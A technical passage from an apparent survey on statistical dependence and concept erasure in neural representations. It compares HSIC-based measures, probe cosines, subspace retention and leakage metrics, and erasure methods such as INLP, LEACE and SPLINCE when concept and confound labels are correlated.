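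A bandwidth can also be so large that the score measures something other than dependence. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) used a score based on HSIC to detect hallucinations, on the hypothesis that a made-up answer depends less on the prompt. It compared the activations of up to 20 prompt tokens with those of an equal number of answer tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the usual biased estimate never exceeded $2.74\times10^{-11}$ on two sets of questions. With so few tokens, chance alone would normally produce much larger values, so the kernel must have treated all the activations as almost identical.

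Chatterjee and colleagues adapted the unbiased estimator by replacing its denominators with powers of $n$, the number of tokens compared, so that it would also work for very short answers. But when every kernel value is 1, the adapted score is $(n-1)/n^2$, which is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.12 for seven and 0.05 for 20, whatever the activations contain. The reported scores ranged from 0 to 0.25 and the best threshold averaged 0.12, consistent with this formula if the threshold fell at about seven tokens. The detector's AUROC reached 0.80 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the SQuAD questions, but much of that performance may come from answer length. HSIC also requires paired observations, but the method selects prompt and answer tokens independently, so nothing pairs a particular prompt token with a particular answer token.

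### High-dimensional activations

Choosing a better bandwidth may not be enough when both variables have many coordinates. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved that, under certain conditions, HSIC with the median bandwidth approaches a sum of squared covariances between single coordinates:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(x,y) \approx \frac{A\,B}{\tau^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\widehat{\mathrm{cov}}^2(x_i,y_j)$$

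Here $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of coordinates in $x$ and $y$, $\tau^2$ is the product of the average squared distances between examples for $x$ and for $y$, and $A$ and $B$ approach constants that depend on the kernels. If every coordinate of $x$ is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $y$, the sum on the right estimates zero, even when the nonlinear dependence is strong. In the limit, with the sample size fixed, their HSIC-based test then detects the dependence no more often than it gives false positives.

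The reason is that distances become nearly equal. For 3,584 independent Gaussian coordinates, the squared distance between two examples has a standard deviation of only 2.4% of its mean. Over such a narrow range, the Gaussian kernel is almost a straight-line function of squared distance, which expands to

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert x'\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot x'$$

Centring the kernel matrix removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one example. This leaves $x\cdot x'$, the linear kernel.

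The result requires both $p$ and $q$ to grow while the sample size stays fixed or grows much more slowly. The variance of every coordinate must stay bounded and away from zero, and the coordinates within each vector must not depend too strongly on each other. Real activations may violate the last condition, since a few directions can account for much of their variance. For growing samples, when each coordinate depends only on a few neighbours, the proof requires far fewer examples than the square root of the number of coordinates. That square root is about 60 for 3,584 coordinates, so the theorem doesn't cover the thousands of examples in a typical probing data set.

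Experiments suggest that the weakness can appear well before either dimension is large. Xu and colleagues generated two variables from an equal mixture of Gaussians with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, so that the overall correlation was zero, and then added coordinates of pure noise. With four coordinates in total, HSIC with the median bandwidth reliably detected the dependence in a reasonably large sample. With 10 or 15, it was less reliable, and a learned kernel needed many fewer examples to detect the dependence. Their tests on this kind of data went up to 50 coordinates, far fewer than in a language model's activations.

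Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to compute HSIC for each pair of coordinates and add up the results. This detects nonlinear dependence between single coordinates and loses little signal when the dependence is linear. When the data are Gaussian and the coordinates within each vector are independent, the equivalent method for distance covariance, a close relative of HSIC, keeps at least 79% of the normalised signal. But two activations with 3,584 coordinates each have 12.8 million pairs, and the sum misses any dependence that appears only when several coordinates are taken together, as with the two coin tosses and their exclusive-or.

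Kuang and colleagues used normalised HSIC to check their image features for pairwise independence, and found lower values than for features from methods that penalise only correlations. This is evidence of less nonlinear dependence between pairs, but pairwise checks of a single representation can also miss joint dependence among three or more features.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a comparison between an activation and one label, because the label has only one coordinate, but the argument about distances still applies to the activation's kernel. HSIC will mainly detect differences between the average activations of the two classes, and may miss differences that are only in variance or in how the coordinates combine. This problem disappears if both quantities are single numbers, such as a probe's score and a confound's label. Applying HSIC to the probe's score is therefore safer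 than applying it to the whole activation, although the score's independence from the confound doesn't show what the rest of the activation contains.

### Why a high value does not measure information kept

HSIC can rise when a variable loses information. In the small example, the HSIC between $x$ and $y=x^2$ is 0.0138. Replacing $x$ with $x^2$ discards the sign of $x$, but raises the HSIC with $y$ to 0.0306 and the normalised HSIC from 0.26 to 1. HSIC rises only because the dependence is now easier for this kernel to detect. The mutual information with $y$ stays at 0.92 bits, because $x$ and $x^2$ both determine $y$.

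HSIC can also fall as the amount of shared information grows. Suppose one variable is an exact copy of another with $m$ equally likely values, and the kernel is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then $(m-1)/m^2$. With two values, the variables share 1 bit and HSIC is 0.25. With 1,024 values, they share 10 bits and HSIC is about 0.001. Normalised HSIC is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't track the amount of shared information either.

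Xu and colleagues show that, for kernels that never exceed 1, half of HSIC is a lower bound on mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The bound can be very loose. For $x$ and $x^2$, it guarantees only 0.01 bits, while the actual mutual information is 0.92 bits. A researcher who wants to know whether a representation still contains the concept should train a probe on it and report the held-out score, and use HSIC only to check dependence on the confound.

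### Marginal and conditional dependence

Even a perfect estimate of the dependence between a probe's score and a confound may not show whether the probe reads the confound. In the running example, the least-squares probe's score has a correlation of 0.84 with the confound $s$. The score of the probe that reads only the concept's coordinate $a$ still has a correlation of 0.57 with $s$, because $s$ is correlated with the concept $c$. With linear kernels, normalised HSIC is the square of these correlations, 0.71 and 0.32. A permutation test with enough examples would reject independence for both probes.

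Among examples with the same concept value $c$, the least-squares score has a correlation of 0.55 with $s$, while the score based on $a$ has exactly zero correlation with it.

| Probe | Correlation with $s$ | With $s$, for fixed $c$ | With $c$, for fixed $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Reads only $a$ | 0.57 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Reads only $b$ | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0 |
| $a - 0.8b$ | 0 | −0.41 | 0.49 |

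The last row shows why low marginal dependence is a poor target when the labels are correlated. The score $a-0.8b$ is uncorrelated overall with the confound $s$, but only because it falls as $s$ rises when $c$ is fixed, which cancels the correlation that comes through the concept. Its AUROC for the concept is only 0.66, compared with 0.92 for $a$ alone. Choosing the probe with the lowest marginal dependence would select $a-0.8b$ over the clean probe $a$.

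Low conditional dependence on the confound isn't enough either, because a probe that gives every example the same score has none. The last column therefore measures how the score depends on the concept when the confound is fixed. If the concept and confound labels are independent in the test data, marginal dependence on $s$ is also a fair measure, because a probe whose score depends only on the concept will have none. This is another reason to collect data with crossed labels.

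### Estimating conditional dependence

With a binary concept, the simplest method is to estimate HSIC separately within each class and average the results, weighted by class size:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(f,s\mid c) = \sum_{v} P(c=v)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(f,s \text{ among examples with } c=v)$$

where $f$ is the probe's score. For a permutation test, shuffle $s$ only among examples with the same $c$. Shuffling across classes would destroy the correlation between the labels as well, and so test marginal dependence instead.

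The result still depends on how many conflict examples there are. When $s$ is also binary, HSIC within a class is

$$2(1-l_{01})\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2 D^2$$

where $l_{01}$ is the kernel value between the two labels, $\pi$ is the share of examples with $s=+1$, and $D$ is the distance between the average features $\phi(f)$ for the two values of $s$. If the labels agree on 90% of examples, $\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$ is 0.0081, compared with 0.0625 when both values of $s$ are equally common. The same effect on the score therefore produces about an eighth of the HSIC. Correlation is affected as well, though less. On data with all four combinations equally common, the same least-squares probe would have a conditional correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.55. Reporting $D^2$, or the change in the average score when $s$ changes, makes it possible to compare data sets with different mixes, but with few conflict examples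 any of these estimates will be noisy.

A continuous concept, such as a rating of how toxic a comment is, rarely takes exactly the same value twice. One option is to divide it into narrow ranges and treat each as a class. Wide ranges leave some variation in the concept, so a clean probe can appear to depend on the confound, while narrow ones contain few examples. If the relationships are linear, partial correlation avoids the need for ranges:

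$$r_{fs\mid c} = \frac{r_{fs} - r_{fc}\,r_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fc}^2)(1-r_{sc}^2)}}$$

It subtracts the correlation that the concept can explain. For the least-squares probe, $r_{fs}=0.84$, $r_{fc}=0.82$ and $r_{sc}=0.80$, which gives 0.55 again. For the probe on $a$, the numerator is $0.57 - 0.71\times0.80 = 0$.

The kernel version removes the concept from the features of $f$ and $s$ before measuring their dependence. Let $K$, $L$ and $M$ be the centred kernel matrices for $f$, $s$ and $c$. Ridge regression on the features of $c$, with penalty $\lambda$, leaves residuals whose kernel matrices are $RKR$ and $RLR$:

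$$R = \lambda(M+\lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}_{\text{res}} = \frac1{n^2}\mathrm{tr}(RKR\;RLR)$$

This also works for continuous confounds and can detect nonlinear dependence. However, if the score rises with $s$ at some values of $c$ and falls at others, the positive and negative dependence can cancel unless $c$ is included alongside $f$ when computing $K$. If the penalty $\lambda$ is too large, the regression removes too little of the concept and creates false dependence. If it is too small, the regression fits noise and can remove real dependence.

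Calibrating a test is also harder, because shuffling $s$ among examples with similar values of $c$ is only approximately valid, unlike shuffling within exact classes. Learned kernels don't yet solve this problem, and Xu and colleagues leave extending them to conditional tests for future work.

All these methods require accurate labels for the concept. Suppose the recorded value of $c$ in the running example is wrong for a random 10% of the data. Holding the recorded label fixed then no longer holds the concept fixed, and $s$ helps predict which labels are wrong. As a result, the clean probe's conditional correlation with the confound rises from 0 to 0.32, although the probe and the activations haven't changed.

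## Splitting the activation space into concept and confound parts

Even when a probe's score doesn't depend on the confound, the rest of the activation may mix the confound with the concept. To find out whether a model represents the two separately, researchers compare the directions that different probes use, or divide the activation space into parts and test what a linear probe can decode from each.

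### The cosine between two probes

The quickest check is to train one probe for the concept and another for the confound, then compute the cosine between their weights:

$$\cos(w_c, w_s) = \frac{w_c^\top w_s}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}$$

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) uses the absolute value of this cosine to judge how much a fine-tuned model depends on a confound. In one experiment, Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify the sentiment of short texts, with negative texts in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training texts had this formatting, Llama's accuracy on unformatted texts was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training without the formatting. The cosine in Llama's deeper layers was about 0.27. In a second experiment, positive texts began with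 "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes could identify the prefix almost perfectly, but the cosine was lower. Singh concludes that a decodable confound does harm mainly when its direction aligns with the concept's.

A third confound, word overlap, weakens that conclusion. Singh also trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where the answer usually matched the amount of word overlap. On Llama, the cosine was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for both word overlap and the speaker prefix. But the gap between accuracy with and without the confound's help was 30 points for the prefix and 15 for word overlap.

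A training penalty on the alignment raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four runs with capitals or word overlap. Identical gains in four separate runs are surprising, so this result needs replication.

The cosine also depends on the data used to train the probes. In the running example, the concept and the confound have separate, perpendicular coordinates, but least-squares probes trained on the original data, where the labels agree 90% of the time, have a cosine of 0.88. Using the difference between class means as each probe's direction gives 0.98. With crossed labels, both values are zero, although the model represents the two properties the same way.

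The choice of inner product matters too. Suppose we double every value of $b$. The least-squares probes halve their weights on $b$ and give the same scores, but their cosine falls from 0.88 to 0.76. An inner product based on the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ avoids this dependence on units:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_c, w_s) = \frac{w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_s}{\sqrt{(w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_c)(w_s^\top \Sigma\, w_s)}}$$

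This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.93 here. The probes that read only $a$ and only $b$ have a cosine of 0.51 by the same measure, although their weights are perpendicular.

Taking the absolute value of the cosine between the probes can also hide whether the concept probe uses the confound. Suppose changing the concept moves the activation along $u$, changing the confound moves it along $v$, and the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is $\kappa$. With crossed labels and little noise, the best concept probe is perpendicular to $v$ and the best confound probe is perpendicular to $u$. In the plane of $u$ and $v$, the cosine between these probes is $-\kappa$. A strongly negative cosine can therefore mean that the probes correct for the overlap between $u$ and $v$, whereas the positive cosine in the running example arises because the concept probe uses the confound.

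A cosine near zero is weak evidence here, as it was for the probes of Choo and colleagues, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions their average absolute cosine is about 0.02, and Singh's final values for the speaker prefix, 0.007 and 0.009, are both smaller. The probes for these texts also came from a set of only 100 examples, and noise in the weights tends to push a cosine towards zero.

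### Four measures for a subspace

Testing what a subspace contains is more informative than measuring its angle to another subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines four measures for a subspace $S$ meant to carry a concept. Two concern the concept, and two concern another property, such as a confound. "Outside $S$" means the activation after removing its component in $S$.

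| Measure | What a linear probe achieves | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the concept inside $S$ | Accuracy on the full activation | Always guessing the commonest class |
| Leakage | Accuracy on the concept outside $S$ | Always guessing the commonest class | Accuracy on the full activation |
| Purity | Error on the other property inside $S$ | Error from guessing the commonest class | Error on the full activation |
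| Interference | Error on the other property outside $S$ | Error on the full activation | Error from guessing the commonest class |

The measures only make sense together. An empty subspace has perfect purity and interference, while the whole activation space has perfect retention and leakage.

Naowarat and colleagues use separate data to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test them. Earlier studies often estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same examples. Reusing examples hides a failure to generalise, because a method can remove a concept from those examples but not from new ones.

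When the concept and confound labels are correlated, leakage and purity can still be poor even if the model keeps the two properties separate. In the running example, coordinate $a$ is the right subspace for the concept by construction. On the original, correlated data, its retention is 84%, but its leakage is 88% because the confound in $b$ predicts the concept better than $a$ does. Its purity is only 23%. With crossed labels, leakage and purity both reach 50%, their best possible values.

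### Why removing a probe's direction can fail

A trained probe's weight vector may be a poor choice for the concept's subspace, because the direction that reads out a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept enters the activation. For example, let the activation be $(c+n,\ n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is noise. Weights of $(1,-1)$ recover the concept perfectly by subtracting the noise. Projecting out that direction leaves a multiple of $c+2n$, which still carries information about the concept. Removing the first coordinate, the only one that contains the concept, leaves only noise.

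Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) tries to remove a property from the activations by training a probe for it, projecting out the probe's weights, and repeating until a new probe does no better than guessing. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can destroy other properties too.

In the maximum-margin example from the first section, the positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), and the first coordinate alone determines the label. The probe weights both coordinates equally, so projecting out its direction moves the points to (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). The first coordinate still distinguishes one positive from one negative, and the second, which should have stayed the same, is now zero for two of the four points. All the points now lie on one line, so a second round of projection removes everything.

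A probe can also seem to detect a property that the activation doesn't contain. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to detect number words, using only sentences with the same length label, so that it had no reason to represent length. They then trained a probe for length on data in which the length and number-word labels agreed to varying degrees. When the labels were independent, the probe was right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy rose as the labels became more correlated, because it could use number words to predict the length label. The same happened with a probe for negation words in a network trained to detect contradictions between sentences.

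Kumar and colleagues tested removal on frozen classifiers that didn't use the confound. A method that removed only the confound would leave the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. On the number-word data, INLP eventually reduced it to 50%. On the contradiction data, accuracy fell to 50% whenever the labels were correlated, and on two tasks with tweets it fell below 60%. In every case, it would be wrong to take the drop as evidence that the model used the confound.

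Stopping projection early can make the classifier worse. On the number-word data at 80% agreement, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier at the point where its accuracy began to drop, a common signal to stop. The original classifier had ignored sentence length, but projection had mixed the two properties, so changing a sentence's length now changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

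Their proposed check is a spuriousness score based on accuracy on conflict examples:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier}}\right|$$

The clean classifier is trained on examples that all have the same value of the confound. In the running example, the least-squares probe classifies 40% of conflict examples correctly and the probe on $a$ classifies 84% correctly, so $\psi$ is 0.53. Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which penalises a network when a second classifier can decode the confound. This reduced the spuriousness score on the contradiction data but left it well above zero. On the number-word data, it made the network use sentence length when ordinary training hadn't.

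### Erasing a label with LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated probes with a single formula, called least-squares concept erasure. It can erase either a concept or a confound. With the activation $(c+n,\ n)$ from above and noise of variance 1, it works as follows:

1. Whiten the activations. Subtract their mean $\mu$ and multiply by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that every direction has variance 1 and different coordinates are uncorrelated.
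2. Compute the covariance between the whitened activations and the label. Here it is (0.89, −0.45).
3. Project each whitened activation onto that direction. The length of this component is exactly $c$.
4. Undo the whitening, which turns the component into $(c, 0)$, and subtract it from the original activation.

The result is $(n, n)$. The label is gone and the noise is intact in both coordinates. An orthogonal projection that removed the first coordinate would leave $(0, n)$, which changes the activation more than necessary. In general,

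$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h-\mu)$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariances and $W^+$ undoes the whitening. A label with $k$ classes takes up at most $k-1$ dimensions. For a two-valued label this simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\beta^\top (h-\mu)}{\beta^\top \sigma}\,\sigma, \qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the covariance between the activation and the label, and $\beta$ contains the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE measures the label information along $\beta$ but subtracts it along $\sigma$, which makes the projection oblique.

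Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent: all classes have the same mean activation, the activation and label have zero covariance, and no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. The first condition implies the last because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class mean, so if all classes share a mean, always predicting the output at that mean does at least as well. They also proved that LEACE changes the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance, whatever inner product defines the distance.

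The guarantee covers convex losses, such as those of logistic and least-squares regression, but not some other scores, such as AUROC. Suppose a feature is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the guarantee holds, but the feature's value is higher for the first class two-thirds of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A nonlinear probe could separate the classes better, and so could the model's later layers. Nonlinear methods, including training against HSIC, are designed to remove this information too.

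In practice, LEACE does much less damage than INLP. To remove part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Both methods remove the same linear information about the tags, so much of the larger increase reflects damage to other features.

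Erasing gender from BERT's activations for the BiasBios biographies did less damage, lowering an occupation classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased activations. This is probably because LEACE equalises men's and women's average activations over the whole dataset, while the gap is measured within each occupation, where the averages can still differ.

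### What the four measures found

Naowarat and colleagues compared LEACE with other ways of estimating a subspace, including using the weights of a logistic regression. The table gives their results, as percentages, for gender and profession in BERT, again using the biographies.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
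| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession, best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, random subspace | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Each method finds a single direction from which a probe can predict gender almost perfectly. But removing the logistic-regression direction barely affects how well a new probe predicts gender, so that direction isn't the only one a probe can use. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the activations. The example with $c+n$ and $n$ shows that some leakage can occur even when the concept enters at only one place. Either way, several subspaces can retain a concept equally well, so conclusions about the shape of one may not hold for another.

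How well gender and profession separate also depends on which subspace one examines. The gender subspace contains almost no information about profession, and removing it does little harm to profession prediction. But the profession subspace that LEACE finds does contain information about gender, and removing it raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. This is partly because one direction can't carry much information about 28 professions, while a subspace for 28 professions has room for gender. Even a random subspace of that size lets a probe predict gender with only 4.6% error. The labels are also correlated, so a subspace that held only profession information would still reveal something about gender, and the best case of 46.5% error can't be reached.

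Phones (speech sounds) and speakers are a cleaner test, because every speaker uses much the same phones. Naowarat and colleagues studied them in HuBERT, a speech model, estimating the subspaces from 40 speakers and testing on 40 others. Retention was 82.6% for the LEACE phone subspace, close to the 87.8% for the full activation. Interference was near its best value in both directions: removing the phone subspace hardly affected speaker recognition, and removing the speaker subspace hardly affected phone recognition.

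Purity is harder to judge because speaker identification failed almost as often in a random subspace of the same size (92.5% error) as in the phone subspace (94.3%). Earlier studies computed phone and speaker subspaces from the principal components of the class means, and took perpendicular subspaces as a sign of separation. But a probe could still identify the phone from a speaker subspace computed this way 61% of the time.

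LEACE also leaked information on new speakers. After it was used to remove phones, a probe still identified them with 29.6% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most common phone. After it was used to remove speaker identity, a probe identified speakers with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for guessing. The leak disappeared when Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from the same data they used to train the probe. LEACE's guarantee therefore held for the data it was fitted on but didn't extend to new speakers, because making the means equal for one set of speakers doesn't ensure they are equal for another.

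Using more speakers helped only partly, as leakage was still 39.7% with 1,172 speakers and a 40-dimensional subspace. Enlarging the subspace to 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions cut leakage to 6.9%, but a probe could then identify about 70% of phones from the subspace. The same difficulty may arise with other properties that, like speaker identity, have no fixed list of classes, such as an author's style.

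### When the labels are correlated

LEACE avoids INLP's repeated damage, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated labels. Suppose we use it to erase the confound from the running example. The covariances of $a$ and $b$ with the confound are 0.8 and 1, and the formula gives

$$a' = 0.89\,(a - 0.8b), \qquad b' = -0.13\,(a-0.8b)$$

LEACE leaves just the score $a - 0.8b$ from the discussion of conditional dependence, whose AUROC for the concept is only 0.66. In two dimensions, every linear method that removes all covariance with the confound leaves either this score or nothing.

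SPLINCE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a second requirement. It removes all covariance with one label while exactly preserving the covariance with another. For two-valued labels, we can write it as

$$r(h) = h - \gamma^\top(h-\mu)\,\sigma_s, \qquad \gamma^\top\sigma_s = 1, \quad \gamma^\top\sigma_c = 0$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ are the activation's covariances with the confound and the concept, and $\gamma$ is a weighted sum of the two labels' least-squares probes. The first condition on $\gamma$ removes the confound. The second ensures that the subtracted quantity has no covariance with the concept, so subtracting it leaves the concept's covariance unchanged.

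This affects a classifier trained before the erasure. In the running example, the original least-squares probe's average score differs by 1.34 between the two concept classes. The difference falls to 0.17 after LEACE but stays at 1.34 after SPLINCE.

But SPLINCE can't restore lost information. Like LEACE, it leaves only $a-0.8b$, which it multiplies by 2.8 in the first coordinate and 2.2 in the second. This scales the noise along with the signal, so the AUROC stays at 0.66. The multiplier in the first coordinate is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which reaches 50 at a correlation of 0.99. More generally, LEACE and SPLINCE remove the same direction, so a new linear probe trained without a penalty performs equally well after either. If the covariances with the two labels point in the same direction, no linear method can remove one and preserve the other.

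LEACE does better when we fit it to data with crossed labels, where the concept and the confound are independent. It then removes $b$ and leaves $a$ alone, with an AUROC of 0.92. Applied to the original data, this eraser fails the test for complete erasure, because a probe can still use $a$ to predict the confound with 77% accuracy. An eraser fitted to the original data passes that test but damages the concept.

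Guerner, Svete and colleagues, in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, use verbs to show that removing a concept can also remove whatever correlates with it. In a language where "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, as "goes", the choice of verb reveals the number, so removing all information about number would also remove information about the verb. To address this, they split each activation into a part inside the proposed subspace and a part outside it, then combine inside and outside parts from different texts, which breaks the correlation between them. They then measure how much each part reveals about the number of the model's next word, using the model's own predictions instead of a probe. The drawback is that the recombined activations may never occur in normal use.

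By this measure, the single direction that LEACE finds for singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 Large contains only about half of the model's information about grammatical number. For grammatical gender in a smaller French model, LEACE erased only about 30% of the information. Guerner and colleagues couldn't determine whether LEACE had picked up correlated features or the model had encoded the rest of the information nonlinearly.

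## Training with an independence penalty

An eraser such as LEACE changes the activations first and leaves the probe for later. A researcher can instead add the independence requirement to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{fit}} + \lambda D$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{fit}}$ is the error in predicting the concept, or in reconstructing the activation from a learned representation. The independence penalty $D$ usually grows with the dependence between the trained output and the confound, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When the concept and confound labels are correlated, it matters a great deal whether $D$ measures marginal or conditional dependence.

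### Marginal and conditional penalties

Take the least-squares probe from the running example, $f = w_a a + w_b b$, and penalise its marginal covariance with the confound:

$$E[(c-f)^2] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(f,s) = 0.8\,w_a + w_b$$

The table shows the solution for several penalty weights, scaled so that $a$ has a weight of 1. The last four columns are AUROCs for the concept. "Crossed" means all four label combinations are equally common.

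| $\lambda$ | Probe | Correlation with $s$ | All | Labels agree | Conflict | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a + 1.31b$ | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1 | $a + 0.53b$ | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 2.8 | $a$ | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | $a - 0.49b$ | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ∞ | $a - 0.8b$ | 0 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A moderate penalty helps, and at a weight of 2.8 the probe happens to match the clean probe exactly. A stronger penalty pushes it past that point towards $a-0.8b$, which subtracts $b$ to remove the score's correlation with the confound. When the labels agree, this subtraction also cancels most of the concept signal, so the AUROC on those examples falls to 0.60.

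Any probe whose predictions are fully independent of the confound must lose accuracy here. Such a probe predicts positive equally often, with probability $q$, for both values of $s$. The concept is positive on 90% of examples with $s=+1$ and on 10% of those with $s=-1$, so the predictions must be wrong on at least $|0.9-q|$ of the first group and $|0.1-q|$ of the second, which averages at least 40%. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 60%, however good the activations are, whereas the clean probe reaches 84%.

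A conditional penalty measures the covariance among examples with the same concept label. In the running example this is $0.36\,w_b$, because $a$ doesn't vary with $s$ once $c$ is fixed. As the penalty weight grows, the probe approaches $a$ and never passes it. A penalty weight of 10 gives $a+0.42b$, with an AUROC of 0.79 on conflict examples, and a weight of 100 gives $a+0.06b$, with an AUROC of 0.91. The factor 0.36 is the variance of $s$ for fixed $c$. It shrinks as conflict examples become rarer, and if the labels always agree, the conditional penalty is zero for every probe.

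The overshoot returns when some concept labels are wrong. With a random 10% of them wrong, a very strong conditional penalty yields $a-0.49b$, which has an AUROC of only 0.79 for the true concept.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove that such losses are general for linear representations with one dimension per label. The total correlation between dimensions and their own labels is highest without constraints, lower or equal if the dimensions must be uncorrelated with each other, and lowest if each dimension may correlate only with its own label. In the running example, the correlation between the concept and its dimension is 0.82, 0.66 and 0.29 in these three cases, compared with 0.71 for the clean probe.

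The strictest constraint gives $a-0.8b$ again. Making the two dimensions uncorrelated with each other gives $a-0.15b$, which is nearly clean, but this partly depends on the noise. If both coordinates were noiseless, so that $a$ and $b$ equalled the two labels, the same constraint would make them worse by turning $a$ into $a-0.5b$.

### Kinds of penalty

Penalties also differ in which forms of dependence they can detect.

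| Penalty | Zero when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | The two directions are perpendicular | Correlation between the scores along them |
| Cross-covariance | Every pair of coordinates is uncorrelated | Nonlinear dependence |
| HSIC | The variables are independent, for suitable kernels | Dependence that the kernel barely registers |
| Adversary | A second network can't predict the confound | Whatever that network fails to learn |

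Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, used an orthogonality penalty on image models. For each concept they fitted the direction that best explains how the activations change with its label. If the rows of $V$ are these directions, scaled to length 1, the penalty is

$$D = \lVert VV^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

The independence penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions. Training with this penalty on 40 attributes of face images, such as beards and neckties, made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular, while their average AUROC fell only slightly.

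The researchers also added a timestamp to 40% of photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A classifier learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from its activations reduced accuracy on clean photographs, because that direction also represented correlated concepts. Subtracting the orthogonalised direction instead gave good accuracy on photographs with and without timestamps.

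Orthogonality is the right target only if the model's own directions are perpendicular, as they are in the running example. There, the differences between class means are proportional to (1, 0.8) for the concept and (0.8, 1) for the confound, and the nearest perpendicular pair is the two coordinate axes. Suppose instead that the labels are crossed, but the concept moves the activation along (1, 0) and the confound moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The nearest perpendicular pair then has (0.95, −0.32) for the concept, and the confound still moves the score along this direction a third as much as the concept does. The direction that ignores the confound is (0.8, −0.6), and finding it requires a penalty on the scores rather than on the angle.

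A cross-covariance penalty does work on scores, or on whole blocks of coordinates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, used one to fine-tune language models that judge the quality of answers in many languages. Such judges tend to prefer machine-translated text to text written by people. The method splits the representation into a part $z_r$ for the judgement and a part $z_b$ for signs of translation, and penalises

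$$D = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_{r,i},\,z_{b,j})^2$$

If the two parts are jointly Gaussian, and the coordinates within each part are uncorrelated with variance 1, then half of this sum approximates the mutual information between the parts, in nats, when their dependence is weak.

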